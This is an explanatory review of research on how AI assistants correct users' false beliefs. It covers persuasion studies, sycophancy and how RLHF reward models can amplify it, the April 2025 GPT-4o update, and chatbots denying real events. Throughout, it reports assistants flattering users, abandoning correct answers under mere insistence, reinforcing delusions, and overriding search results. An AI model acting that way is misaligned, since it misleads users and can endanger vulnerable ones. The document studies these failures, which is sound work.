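Current assistants may already be more polite than they need to be. Dönmez and Falenska (2025), in *I understand your perspective*, had three older models write counter-arguments to posts from Change My View, a forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. Nearly all of the models' replies expressed trust in the other person, often opening with the phrase in the paper's title. Such expressions were among the rarest features of the human comments that had changed someone's view. Paid raters still found the models' arguments more agreeable, and in 83% of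 comparisons judged them more likely to change the poster's mind. But no poster read the models' replies, so the raters were guessing, and their guesses may mainly show that people like this style.

### Who people think is correcting them

Beliefs about the source can affect persuasion more than tone does. Ballot and colleagues expected people to be less defensive with a machine because losing an argument to one is less embarrassing than losing to a person. They recruited people in Britain and the United States with negative attitudes to COVID-19 vaccines, and the final analysis included 554 who held a conspiracy theory about COVID-19. Some knew they were debating an AI, while others thought they were debating a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the replies in both groups, using the same informal style. A control group chatted with the model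 about the fire service.

Ballot and colleagues found the opposite of what they had predicted. Belief fell by about 7 points among people who knew they were talking to an AI and by about 13 points among those who thought they were talking to a person. It barely changed in the control group. People also found the AI slightly more threatening to their freedom and their public self-image, and considerably less neutral.

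This conflicts with the experiment by Boissin and colleagues, in which the label made no difference. One reason may be that their label said only "expert", and only 45% of the people shown it wrote something afterwards that clearly referred to a human. But leaving out the 21% who suspected an AI did not change the result. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people are warier of AI when their health is at stake, and that attitudes to chatbots may have become more negative between the two experiments.

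Their method may also have enlarged the difference, because they excluded 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a human. This could have left a more trusting group to compare with everyone who saw the AI label. The excluded people resembled the others in age, education and initial belief, but nobody measured how trusting they were. Even if the finding holds, an honest assistant can't pose as a person to take advantage of it.

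When a model corrects a user, seeming neutral may matter more than seeming gentle. Ballot and colleagues found that perceived neutrality accounted for a good part of the gap between the labels, while threats to freedom and face had no clear role. But they measured neutrality after the debate, so some people may have called their partner neutral because they found the arguments convincing.

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, avoided that problem by changing how neutral the model seemed before the conversation began. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held a belief that most academic economists reject, for example that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Each participant had a three-round conversation with GPT-4.1, which tried to talk them out of the belief.

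Beforehand, a quarter of participants read nothing, and a quarter read a general note that AI systems can be biased. The rest read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the political party they opposed. Half of this last group also read about donations and remarks by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and saw a photograph of him with a politician from that party. Altman has supported both parties, so Republicans and Democrats could each receive a true but one-sided account.

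Without a warning, agreement with the false belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. After the strongest warning, it fell by 0.86 points, which is 28% less (plausible range 16% to 40%). Among people who strongly agreed at first, the share who completely reversed their view dropped from 34% to 22%. The shorter party warning reduced persuasion almost as much as the longer one, and both reduced it significantly more than the general note about bias. The effect did not differ significantly between Republicans and Democrats.

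The 28% figure may be too low. No group discussed an unrelated topic, so some of the 1.20-point fall may have had nothing to do with the correction. If 0.2 points of the fall would have happened anyway in every group, the warning removed about a third of the model's real effect. Most of the effect would still remain, even though the warning directly attacked the model's fairness.

DiGiuseppe and Robison also used a language model to compare transcripts and judge how people behaved. People who had seen the strongest warning wrote more and argued more, and showed little sign of dismissing the model or giving up. Afterwards, they also trusted AI slightly less and were less willing to let it challenge their political views again. Belief, trust and willingness to return all moved in the same direction here, which often doesn't happen when only the tone changes.

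An assistant gives people reason to think it has taken a side when it uses loaded terms for one party's policies or remarks on the kind of person who believes a claim. It can avoid doing this, though it can't control what politicians or newspapers say about its maker, which can also make it seem partisan.

### People who refuse to be corrected

Average results don't show that some people leave a conversation angry. *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (Wardle, Brown and Scales, 2026) draws on transcripts from the 2024 debunking study to describe how participants resisted. Some simply reported that they hadn't changed their minds. Others were furious, including one who was "sick of talking to a pile of wires and electrical impulses".

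Several resisters treated the model as a person with poor judgement. One told it, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker." Another said it took anything in writing as the truth. Researchers usually expect people to trust a machine more when it seems human, but these participants saw it as naive and gullible, and used those human failings as reasons to ignore its arguments. Reassurance could easily make this worse, because a cheerful assistant quoting official sources looks gullible to someone who thinks those sources lie.

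That objection is sometimes reasonable, because an assistant that only repeats an agency's conclusion hasn't shown why the agency deserves trust. It would do better to explain how the agency reached that conclusion, or to point to evidence that doesn't depend on the agency. This seems more promising than extra warmth, though the transcripts can't show that it works.

Wardle and colleagues worry that the conversations may have strengthened some resisters' beliefs, and that people who think "All AI chatbots are programmed by liberals" may come to distrust such systems in general. They do not measure either effect. Backfire effects across whole groups are rare, but a minority could still become surer of their belief while the group's average belief falls. Researchers could test this by checking whether more people become surer after a debunking dialogue than after an unrelated chat.

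How people respond to correction depends partly on how they think. In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues found that belief fell more among people who scored higher on actively open-minded thinking, a willingness to consider views that conflict with one's own. Martel and colleagues found that such people also accepted corrective comments more readily, whether the comment was direct or hedged. So there may be no tone that wins over someone determined not to listen, and an assistant that keeps searching for one will probably annoy them more.

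### Rewriting the statin correction

The best of the four replies to the statin user was already courteous. A revised version could be a little fuller:

> "For people who have had a heart attack, trials show that statins do much more good than harm overall. If 100 of them take one for five years, about 10 avoid a heart attack, stroke or similar event. About 1 gets muscle aches because of the drug, and serious muscle damage is much rarer. Statins can also bring on diabetes sooner in people who were already close to it. The leaflet lists dozens of other side effects, which can make the risks seem bigger, but trials found no clear sign that statins cause most of them. If you've had a bad reaction yourself, I'd like to know, because that could change the balance for you. It's your decision. I'd talk to your doctor before you stop, because a different dose or another statin might suit you better.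 You could write: 'I'm thinking of stopping my statin. My main worry is ___. Can we talk about what stopping would mean for me, and what else I could try?'"

The opening replaces "I don't think that's right" with a plain statement about statins. Martel and colleagues found that hedging a correction did not clearly make people more likely to believe it, so there is little reason to soften a well-established fact. A sentence about statins should also be less likely to make the user lose face than a sentence about their mistake. This follows from politeness theory, but none of these experiments tested it.

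Including the figures has the strongest support, because debunking dialogues work mainly by supplying relevant evidence, and they work about as well when the replies are short. Saying that 10 people avoid a serious event may also make the reply more welcome, since it is the kind of positive information that Calabrese and colleagues added to their corrections. Listing the harms is necessary for accuracy. It might also make the assistant seem more neutral, which the work on perceived bias suggests would help, but nobody has tested that with a list of side effects.

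The lines about the leaflet give the user a respectable explanation for their mistake. They also address a specific reason for the belief, as successful debunking dialogues do. But the user never mentioned a leaflet, and if the belief came from a brother-in-law or a video, the guess may seem irrelevant or faintly condescending. It is therefore only plausible that these lines would help. An assistant that already knew the user's reason should address that reason instead.

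Inviting the user to mention a bad reaction is also untested as a way to reduce reactance. The better reason to do so is medical, because someone who has had serious muscle damage on a statin needs different advice. The invitation also shows that the assistant could change its advice, which should reassure users who suspect that its answer was fixed before they spoke. Participants in the experiment by Cox and colleagues made that complaint about the direct chatbot.

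"It's your decision" has some direct support. Cox and colleagues describe earlier research by Carpenter and Pascual in which people felt less threatened by a request, and complied more often, when it ended with a reminder that they were free to refuse. That research was about requests, so it fits this line, which is about taking a drug rather than whether the drug works. The advice to see a doctor includes a reason because of the thermostat experiment, although a heart attack is much more serious than a change in room temperature.

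The draft message stays because the user asked for it. One participant in the study by Cox and colleagues complained that the chatbot "was not doing what I asked it to do", and the statin user might well feel the same after five paragraphs of advice and no message. None of the experiments compared putting the draft first with putting it last. A correction is harder to miss if it comes first, but opening with the draft immediately shows that the assistant is willing to help. If the user seems impatient, the assistant could reasonably cut the correction to its first two paragraphs to get to the message sooner.

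## Why do assistants give way when a user insists on a false claim?

A good correction achieves little if the assistant abandons it at the first objection. Suppose the statin user reads the trial figures and replies, "No, that's wrong. I've read a lot about this." The reply contains no new facts about statins or the user's health. Many assistants would still apologise, agree that the evidence is mixed, and draft the message the user first asked for.

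### Three forms of sycophancy

Sycophancy takes several forms, which researchers usually test separately. An assistant may accept a false premise in the user's question. If someone asks which supplement should replace their statin, "since statins do more harm than good", an assistant that just lists supplements endorses the claim without stating it. An assistant may also give correct trial figures, then retract them because the user objects. Or it may flatter the user, perhaps by calling the decision to stop taking statins "brave and well informed".

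A model may accept a false premise because it knows nothing about the topic rather than because it is sycophantic, so a careful test also asks the question without any hint of what the user thinks. Flattery is harder to test for because there is often no correct amount of praise. One solution, used in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), is to describe the same quarrel to a model twice, once from each person's side. If the model tells both people they did nothing wrong, it is probably siding with whoever is asking.

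### How training can reward agreement

Assistants may give way because of a common method of post-training, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two replies to the same message and choose the one they prefer. A second model, called the reward model, learns to score replies in a way that predicts these choices. The developer then adjusts the assistant so that its replies score higher, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If people slightly prefer agreeable replies, this process can give the assistant a strong tendency to agree.

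*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out the mathematics of this effect. To illustrate how large it could be, suppose that before RLHF an assistant gives way to a certain false claim in 10% of its replies and corrects it in the other 90%. Suppose also that people comparing the two kinds of reply prefer the agreeable one 55% of the time.

Many reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the chance that reply A beats reply B depends only on the difference between their scores:

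> P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Rearranging this gives the difference in scores, or reward gap, that would explain a given rate of wins:

> reward gap = ln(P ÷ (1 − P)) = ln(0.55 ÷ 0.45) ≈ 0.20

Training then looks for the version of the assistant with the highest value of:

> average score − w × distance from the starting model

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another, and w is the weight of the penalty. The best possible solution multiplies the starting probability of each reply by e^(score ÷ w), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. For two kinds of reply, this means:

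> new odds of giving way = old odds × e^(reward gap ÷ w)

If the penalty w is 0.1, training multiplies the odds that the assistant gives way by e^2.0, or about 7.4. The odds rise from 1 to 9, or 0.11, to about 0.82, so the assistant goes from giving way in 10% of its replies to about 45%. With w at 0.2, the rate would rise only to about 23%. If the correction had won 55% of the comparisons instead, the same training with w at 0.1 would have cut the rate from 10% to about 1.5%.

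The example assumes that all agreeable replies share one score and all corrections share another, that people's choices follow the formula, that the reward model learns those choices perfectly, and that training finds the best solution. Real training only approximates these conditions. Scores also vary within each kind of reply, and because the formula is exponential, a few agreeable replies with very high scores can increase sycophancy even if corrections score better on average.

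The effect is small when the starting model almost never gives way, because training has little to amplify. An assistant that gave way 0.1% of the time before training would still do so less than 1% of the time afterwards. That may be one reason models hold firm more often on familiar facts. All seven older models described in the University of Arizona's *Study: Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument* were more susceptible to misinformation on obscure topics.

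Shapira and colleagues tested whether publicly available reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, so training on these scores would reward a lot of errors.

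The researchers then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As they increased the number of replies, false agreement became more common on questions where agreement scored higher, and less common on the rest. This is good evidence that the scores affect behaviour as the theory predicts, but weaker evidence about products such as ChatGPT, whose makers keep their reward models private.

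People who rate replies may prefer an agreeable one because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues suspect that this bias is strongest when the person who wrote the message also rates the reply. They didn't test this, but ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons collect ratings this way.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it praised and agreed with almost anything, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, the company said the model had flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

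OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It said that this and other changes had together probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The explanation fits the theory well, but OpenAI did not publish a test showing how much each change contributed.

OpenAI's checks before launch also failed to catch the problem. A small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it, while some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test specifically for sycophancy and went with the users' reaction. But asking users whether they like a model won't reveal that it has learned to win their approval by agreeing with them.

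### How often current models give way

UNESCO and University College London tested models on climate science for *Can We Trust AI on Climate?*, a report released in November 2026. According to *AI gets climate science right* (2026), a UN news story in Global Issues, researchers challenged correct answers from 15 models, first by only disagreeing, then by claiming expertise, and eventually by offering fabricated evidence. Every model gave way at some point. Heath (2026) reports in *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information* that accuracy dropped by 31 to 35 percentage points when users disagreed with correct answers.

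Of the answers that models changed, about eight in ten changed at the first sign of disagreement. This is a share of the changed answers, not of all the correct answers the models gave. If a model changed 40 answers out of 100, about 32 would have changed after the first objection.

The two accounts differ on how badly the models failed. Heath writes that every model ended up confirming false statements, whereas Global Issues reports that only some could be pushed into endorsing false claims, for example that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change. A model can abandon a correct answer without endorsing a false one, for instance by calling a settled question uncertain. The safer conclusion is that all 15 models gave way and at least some endorsed falsehoods.

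A model that changes its answer after "I don't think that's right" is being sycophantic, but one that changes its answer because of a fabricated study may only be gullible, particularly if it can't look the study up. Most of the changes came at the first disagreement, so sycophancy seems to have been the larger problem.

Instructions can make a big difference to whether an assistant gives way. Naveed and Fain tested GPT-5.4-mini with different system prompts. The "objective" prompt told it to put accuracy first and to change its position only for new evidence or a valid reason, while the "hard-sycophantic" prompt told it to put agreement first. The baseline had no such prompt.

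| System prompt | Agreed with the user's stated view | Accuracy when a user kept objecting |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 54.8% | 81.9% |
| Baseline | 71.7% | 59.6% |
| Hard-sycophantic | 89.5% | 8.7% |

The middle column covers questions about users' opinions, where agreement isn't always a mistake. The last column covers questions about common misconceptions. GPT-5.4-mini is a small model, and results vary widely even between models from one company, as in the earlier comparison of Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.

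Assistants sometimes give way before a user insists. The campaign group Global Witness had researchers pose as people with different outlooks and ask chatbots about climate change. The Nerve's *'A solid line-up of truth-tellers'* (2025) reports that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, gave climate denial content to a user who seemed to distrust science. ChatGPT's answers also varied with the persona.

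Audits of public chatbots measure how often they repeat falsehoods, but don't always show why. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found that 11 leading chatbots repeated false claims about the news more than 28% of the time in January 2026. Sycophancy may explain some of these errors, but a chatbot may also repeat a false claim because an unreliable website reported it.

### Training models to be warm

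Polite corrections annoy people less, so developers have a good reason to make assistants friendly. However, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) found in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* that doing so can make assistants less accurate. They took real conversations between people and chatbots, had the chatbots' replies rewritten in a warmer style without changing their content, and trained five models to imitate the rewritten replies. They then compared each warm model with its original on questions about medicine, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

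The warm models' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher on average. The difference grew to 11 points when the user stated a false belief and to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, but the 7.4-point average is a better guide to ordinary questions.

The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026) gives an example. When asked whether Adolf Hitler escaped to Argentina in 1945, the original model correctly answered that he had killed himself in Berlin. The warm model invited the user to "dive into this intriguing piece of history together" and said declassified documents supported the idea of an escape.

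Sycophancy explains only some of the warm models' extra errors, because they also made more mistakes when the user expressed no belief. Most did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so they had not simply lost their knowledge. Retraining alone doesn't explain the errors either, because three of the original models stayed about as accurate or improved when Ibrahim and colleagues trained them on cold, blunt versions of the same replies.

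Models trained to write warmly probably give way more often because people who write warmly also tend to avoid contradicting others, and a model that learns the style may learn the habit too. This experiment did not reward models for agreeing, so human ratings are not the only source of sycophancy. System prompts that asked for warmth had weaker and less consistent effects than training did. Training on warm replies that firmly correct the user might avoid much of this effect, but the experiment did not test it.

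### What agreement does to users

People tend to trust a model more when it is sycophantic. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) describes two experiments in which people discussed personal conflicts, either imagined or from their own lives. Participants who received sycophantic replies rated their trust in the model's competence 6% higher than other participants did in one experiment and 8% higher in the other, and their trust in its morals 6% and 9% higher. They were also more willing to use the model again. Naveed and Fain note that sycophantic replies made people surer of their own position and less willing to repair the relationship with the other person.

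In Naveed and Fain's experiments, 200 people discussed policies such as a four-day working week and 198 others got feedback on emails they had written. People found the objective version of GPT-5.4-mini less respectful and less satisfying than any other version, and trusted it less than the baseline. But the sycophantic versions did no better than the baseline, so an ordinary assistant may already be about as agreeable as users want. Each experiment had only about 50 people per version, however, so small differences could easily have gone unnoticed.

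The objective version may have received low ratings partly because of the topic. Whether to adopt a four-day week has no known answer, so participants saw the model disagree with them but had little chance to see that it was more accurate. They might have valued it more if it had caught a mistake that would have cost them money. The versions did not differ significantly in how often people changed their opinions, but people who talked to the objective one were more likely to become less confident.

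An assistant that agrees with users can also make them more certain without telling them anything false. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) explains this with a model of an ideally rational user, and tests it with a task where people try to find a hidden rule about numbers. As an invented example, suppose the rule is "any three rising numbers" and the user guesses "three numbers that go up by two". A sycophantic assistant offers examples that fit the guess, such as 8, 10, 12. If ten times as many sequences fit the real rule as fit the guess, a user who thinks the examples are random should multiply the odds of the guess against the real rule by ten after each one. Someone who started at odds of 1 to 100 would reach 10 to 1 after three examples. A single random example such as 3, 10, 50 would have shown that the guess was wrong.

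### When the false belief is a delusion

An assistant's agreement may do the most harm when the user has a delusion, a false belief held firmly despite clear evidence against it, often because of a mental illness such as psychosis. The user may have withdrawn from anyone who would question the belief, and may act on it by stopping their medication or confronting a neighbour.

In *The Psychogenic Machine*, Au Yeung and colleagues (2025) tested eight models on 16 simulated 12-turn conversations in which the user became increasingly delusional. They scored each reply from 0 (brought the user back towards reality) to 2 (amplified the delusion), and the average was 0.91. The models offered safety advice in only about a third of the turns that called for it, and did worse when the user hinted at the delusion instead of stating it openly. The simulations can't show how the replies would affect a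 real person.

The number of people at risk could be large. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that would be roughly 560,000 people. The estimate doesn't show that ChatGPT made any of them ill, since people with psychosis use chatbots for the same reasons as everyone else.

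Work from 2026 helps explain how a conversation could make a delusion worse. The number task shows that selective agreement can make even a rational person too certain. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra et al., 2026) simulated users who reason perfectly and found that some still became confident in false beliefs. Preventing the chatbot from saying anything false did not eliminate the problem, because it could still choose which true facts to mention. Ibrahim and colleagues' finding that warm models make more errors with sad users is also worrying, though their experiments did not involve delusions. None of this work shows how often a chatbot causes a delusion in someone who would otherwise have stayed well.

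An assistant can be kind to a deluded user without agreeing with them. If someone writes that their neighbours are sending signals through the wall, the assistant could say that this sounds frightening, that it sees no evidence of signals, and that a doctor or someone the user trusts could help. A long attempt to debunk the belief seems riskier. The debunking experiments recruited people who believed conspiracy theories, so they provide little guidance on talking to someone in a psychotic episode.

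### Remedies that can make a model stubborn

If ratings that favor agreement cause sycophancy, developers could rely less on users' reactions to their own conversations and more on independent raters who check the facts. Shapira and colleagues also suggest supervision based on explicit rules or on other models, although a model used to rate replies may have learned the same bias in its own training.

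They also propose a more direct remedy, subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the assistant agrees with a false belief. In the worked example, a penalty of 0.20 would exactly cancel the advantage of agreeable replies and keep the rate of giving way at 10%. The theory shows that a penalty of the right size changes the rest of the assistant's behaviour as little as possible. But a person or program has to decide whether the user's belief is false and whether the reply endorses it, which is hard when the reply only hints at agreement. If a true belief is misjudged as false, the penalty trains the assistant to reject it.

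Developers can also instruct the assistant to keep its answer when a user disagrees, as the objective prompt did. That prompt made an exception for new evidence, but the test behind the 81.9% figure mostly measured whether the model kept its answer when a user argued for a different one. A model that never changed its answer could have scored just as well. In the experiments described earlier, prompts and training against sycophancy sometimes did make models less responsive to trustworthy sources or good evidence.

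### Telling evidence from insistence

A fair test has to include cases where the assistant should change its answer. It also has to vary what the user offers, as in these examples about statins.

| The assistant's first answer | The user's reply | A good response |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | "No, that's wrong." | Keep the answer and explain it |
| Correct | Cites a study that doesn't support their claim | Explain the problem and keep the answer |
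| Wrong | "No, that's wrong." | Check again, and change the answer if there is an error |
| Wrong | Quotes the trial result that the assistant misread | Change the answer |

Suppose assistant A drops 5% of its correct answers when a user merely insists, and fixes 20% of its wrong answers when the user provides good evidence. Assistant B drops 10% and fixes 90%. A test of insistence alone would rank A higher, but most people would be better off with B. Testing only whether a model fixes its mistakes would also mislead. Four of the seven older models in the University of Arizona study corrected every error when given a second chance, but a model that changed every answer would also abandon all its wrong ones, along with its correct ones.

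Researchers can separate the effect of insistence from the effect of evidence by changing one at a time. They can keep the evidence the same and make the user more insistent, or keep the tone the same and have the user cite a relevant trial instead of only objecting. A model that changes its answer because of insistence alone is being sycophantic, while one that changes it only when the user cites the trial is probably responding to evidence. The user's challenges should also be about equally long, since the model might otherwise be reacting to the amount of text.

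Some models will fail such a test because they judge evidence poorly. In the UNESCO and University College London study, even the strongest models correctly judged whether evidence supported a scientific claim only 71% to 77% of the time, according to Global Issues. Such a model could give way to a bad argument even if it had no tendency to please users. Researchers therefore also need to test it on the same evidence without a user pressing for an answer.

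The assistant can sometimes find out which kind of objection it faces by asking. "I've read a lot about this" gives it no reason to change the trial figures, but it could ask the statin user what they read. It should keep its correction if they mention a video saying that statins are poison, but change its advice if they mention a specialist's letter about muscle damage from their last statin.

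## How firm should an assistant be when it may be wrong?

An assistant that keeps its answer under pressure helps the user only if the answer was right. The statin figures come from large trials, so an assistant has good reason to defend them. But suppose the user writes, "The maker recalled my statin last week because of contamination." An assistant whose training data ends a year earlier has no record of any recall. If it insists there was no recall, the user may go on taking contaminated tablets.

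### Confidence, wording and persistence

A model's confidence in an answer can differ from the confidence it expresses to the user through phrases such as "trials clearly show" or "I think". Researchers can estimate how confident the model is from the probabilities it assigns to possible answers, or by asking the same question many times and counting how often the answer stays the same. Both differ from persistence, which is how firmly the model keeps its answer when the user objects. One model might give the same statin figures in 99 attempts out of 100, introduce them with "I may be mistaken", and drop them at the first objection. Another might guess a date, state it flatly and defend it for ten turns.

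Calibration is the match between how confident a model is, or sounds, and how often it is right. A model that gives 400 answers, each with a stated confidence of 90%, is well calibrated if about 360 are correct. If only 280 (70%) are correct, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

A model can be well calibrated on average and still be badly overconfident on some topics, though. Suppose 300 of those questions are about settled facts and the model gets 294 right, while 100 are about last month's news and it gets 66 right. The total is 360 of 400, or 90%, so the model looks perfectly calibrated. But it is right 98% of the time on settled facts and only 66% of the time on news, and the user can't tell the difference because the model says "90% sure" in both cases.

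Models can also misjudge what they know. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026), two of Alibaba's Qwen models claimed to know about 70% of a set of facts but answered only 36% to 37% correctly, when guessing would have scored 27%. Llama-3.3-70B did no better than chance on facts from after mid-2021, yet claimed to know facts from as late as early 2023. Post-training seems to affect this a lot. According to *LLMLagBench* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash declined to answer 99% of questions about events after its training data ended, while the small model Gemma 3-4B declined 13%.

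### When most corrections are mistaken

Suppose users make 1,000 factual claims to an assistant, and 200 of them are false. The assistant disputes 90% of the false claims and 5% of the true ones. On recent events, where its knowledge is out of date, it might dispute 30% of the true claims.

| | Disputes 5% of true claims | Disputes 30% of true claims |
|---|---|---|
| False claims it disputes | 180 of 200 | 180 of 200 |
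| True claims it disputes | 40 of 800 | 240 of 800 |
| All disputes | 220 | 420 |
| Share of disputes in which it is right | 82% | 43% |

The assistant spots the same share of false claims in both columns, but in the second, when it tells a user they are wrong, the user is probably right. The result also depends on how often users are wrong. If only 50 of the 1,000 claims were false, even an assistant that disputed 5% of true claims would be right in slightly less than half of its disputes.

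Language models can misjudge political headlines often enough to matter. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, found that ChatGPT 3.5 called 18 of 20 false headlines false, but also called 4 of 20 true headlines false. At those rates, it would be right 53% of the time when it disputed a claim in the example.

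Newer systems do better. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) gave GPT-5.1 web search and set up left-leaning and right-leaning versions, which caught 85% to 91% of false headlines and correctly labelled 80% to 91% of true ones. If the remaining true headlines had all been labelled false, 52% to 72% of the disputes in the example would be right. The real share would be higher because the chatbots could also answer "unverifiable". The study's headlines were also probably harder to judge than most everyday claims, since over a third of the true ones came from fact-checking organisations.

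A model trained a year ago would have no record of last week's statin recall whether or not it happened, so the missing record gives the assistant almost no reason to lower its estimate that the user is right, which starts at 80% in the example. Background knowledge can still count against a claim, but surprising events happen.

An assistant should therefore search before it disputes anything that could have changed since its training. If searching cut its wrong disputes from 30% of true claims to 5%, it would make 200 fewer mistaken corrections per 1,000 claims and catch as many false ones. If it can't search, it can tell the user when its information ends and suggest asking a pharmacist about the recall. Searching matters less for well-established facts, such as whether statins prevent heart attacks.

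### Real events that assistants denied

Assistants have repeatedly told people that real events didn't happen. For example, Meta's assistant sometimes denied that the July 2024 attempt on Donald Trump's life had taken place. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global policy, acknowledged this in a blog post described in *Meta Trump shooting AI hallucinations*.

The best-documented case is from 3 January 2026, when United States forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Hours later, the magazine Wired asked several chatbots about the capture and reported their answers in *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees*. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen," and suggested that the user had mixed up real events with misleading accounts of them. Claude first said it had no information about a capture, but then searched the web, listed ten news sources and summarised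 the morning's events correctly. Google's chatbot also got the news right, as Marcus notes in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*.

CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web* (2026) reports that Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, also denied the capture. It said that any sensational claims the user was seeing "likely originate from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios". This kind of reply does more damage than a plain error because it gives users a reason to distrust the accurate reports they have read.

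Wired described the wrong answers as expected behaviour for models whose training data ends at a fixed date. Researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center disagreed. Two days after the raid, they asked ChatGPT the same question, and it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Columbia Journalism Review concludes that the fault lay in how the system decides when to search. Fewer reports were available in the first hours, but Claude found ten, so the shortage can't be the whole explanation.

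Some assistants also persist in the mistake. *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot* (2026), a post on the blog In That Howling Infinite, records a user's long argument with a chatbot that disputed Maduro's capture months after the event. The chatbot admitted its error when the user asked again in May. This is only one person's account, though.

### How much search helps

Search has fixed much of this problem, provided the assistant searches and finds the right page. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models over two weeks in February 2026 on 2,100 multiple-choice questions about that day's BBC News reports. With search on, the models answered 88% correctly, and the best, Gemini 3 Flash, reached almost 96%. Turning search off lowered accuracy by 31 to 46 percentage points on the questions about the United States and Canada.

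Over 70% of all errors arose because a model found nothing useful or found a similar source with different details. The models did worst in Hindi, at 79%, partly because they often relied on English sources that gave different figures from the Hindi reports. In another 8% of errors, a model overrode what it had found with its own reasoning or prior beliefs, so an assistant can search and still deny a real event.

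A search can also go wrong if the assistant assumes the user's version of events is true. Suzgun and colleagues gave four of the models questions that contained a subtle false detail. The models answered 88% to 96% of ordinary questions correctly, but only 19% to 70% of these, and GPT-5 accepted the false detail 64% of the time. An assistant should look for evidence on whether the user's claim is true, not only for material that fits it.

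Web access has mixed effects on misinformation for a similar reason. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that web access made chatbots more accurate on some questions but led them to spread falsehoods on others.

An assistant's knowledge can be out of date about older research as well as news. When McIntosh and Agrawal (2026), in *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax*, asked ChatGPT for trustworthy research on whether soy labels affect taste, it recommended a study without mentioning that the journal had retracted it in 2017. It also called another paper the "one authoritative citation" on a question about the immune system, although that paper had been retracted in 2024 for falsified data. An assistant that corrects a user by citing a study should check that the study has not been retracted.

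### What accuracy audits count as an error

Published error rates for assistants range from about 12% to 45%, largely because auditors ask different questions and count different things as errors. *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a project of European public broadcasters through the EBU, applies the strictest standard, with journalists grading more than 3,000 answers for sourcing and context as well as accuracy. Since February 2026, reporters at the British fact-checking charity Full Fact have instead been asking chatbots about claims the charity is about to check.

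| Audit | Questions | What counts as an error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huo, July 2026 | 30 questions about false stories from China, Iran and Russia | Failing to debunk the story clearly, including mixed answers | About 25% |
| Full Fact, from February 2026 | Claims circulating online in Britain | A major factual error | 39 errors in five months, with no overall rate |
| Suzgun and colleagues, February 2026 | Multiple-choice questions about same-day news | Choosing the wrong option | 12% |
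| NewsGuard, January 2026 | 10 false claims in the news | Repeating the claim | More than 28% |
| EBU, 2025 | Questions about the news | Any significant problem, including poor sourcing | 45% |

The measured error rate can depend on what counts as an error. In the EBU study, 81% of answers had some kind of problem and 45% had a significant one, according to the Pew Research Center, but only about a fifth had major accuracy problems. The 12% figure would also be higher if the chatbots had to write their answers without options to choose from. When Suzgun and colleagues removed the options in a one-day check, accuracy fell by 16 to 17 points.

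Comparisons over time can also mislead. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reported that chatbots repeated false claims 18% of the time in August 2024 and 35% a year later. But developers had made the chatbots decline fewer questions over that year, which gave them more chances to repeat falsehoods. On questions about BBC content, however, the EBU notes that the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% to 37% between two studies.

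These audits provide little evidence of how often assistants dispute true claims. Huo's and NewsGuard's tests used only false stories, so a chatbot that doubted everything could do very well on them. Full Fact did find a few false denials. When its reporters asked again about a claim that Britain had banned New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, Grok corrected an earlier mistake about him but said he wasn't the mayor. A Gemini model also insisted that real footage of a 2020 market fire was AI-generated.

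Google and OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used developer tools instead of the ordinary apps. Google added that some of the Gemini models were out of date, and that its website consistently debunked the same claims when the company retested them. These objections make the results a weaker guide to what most users see, though a company's own retest after a complaint isn't a fair sample either.

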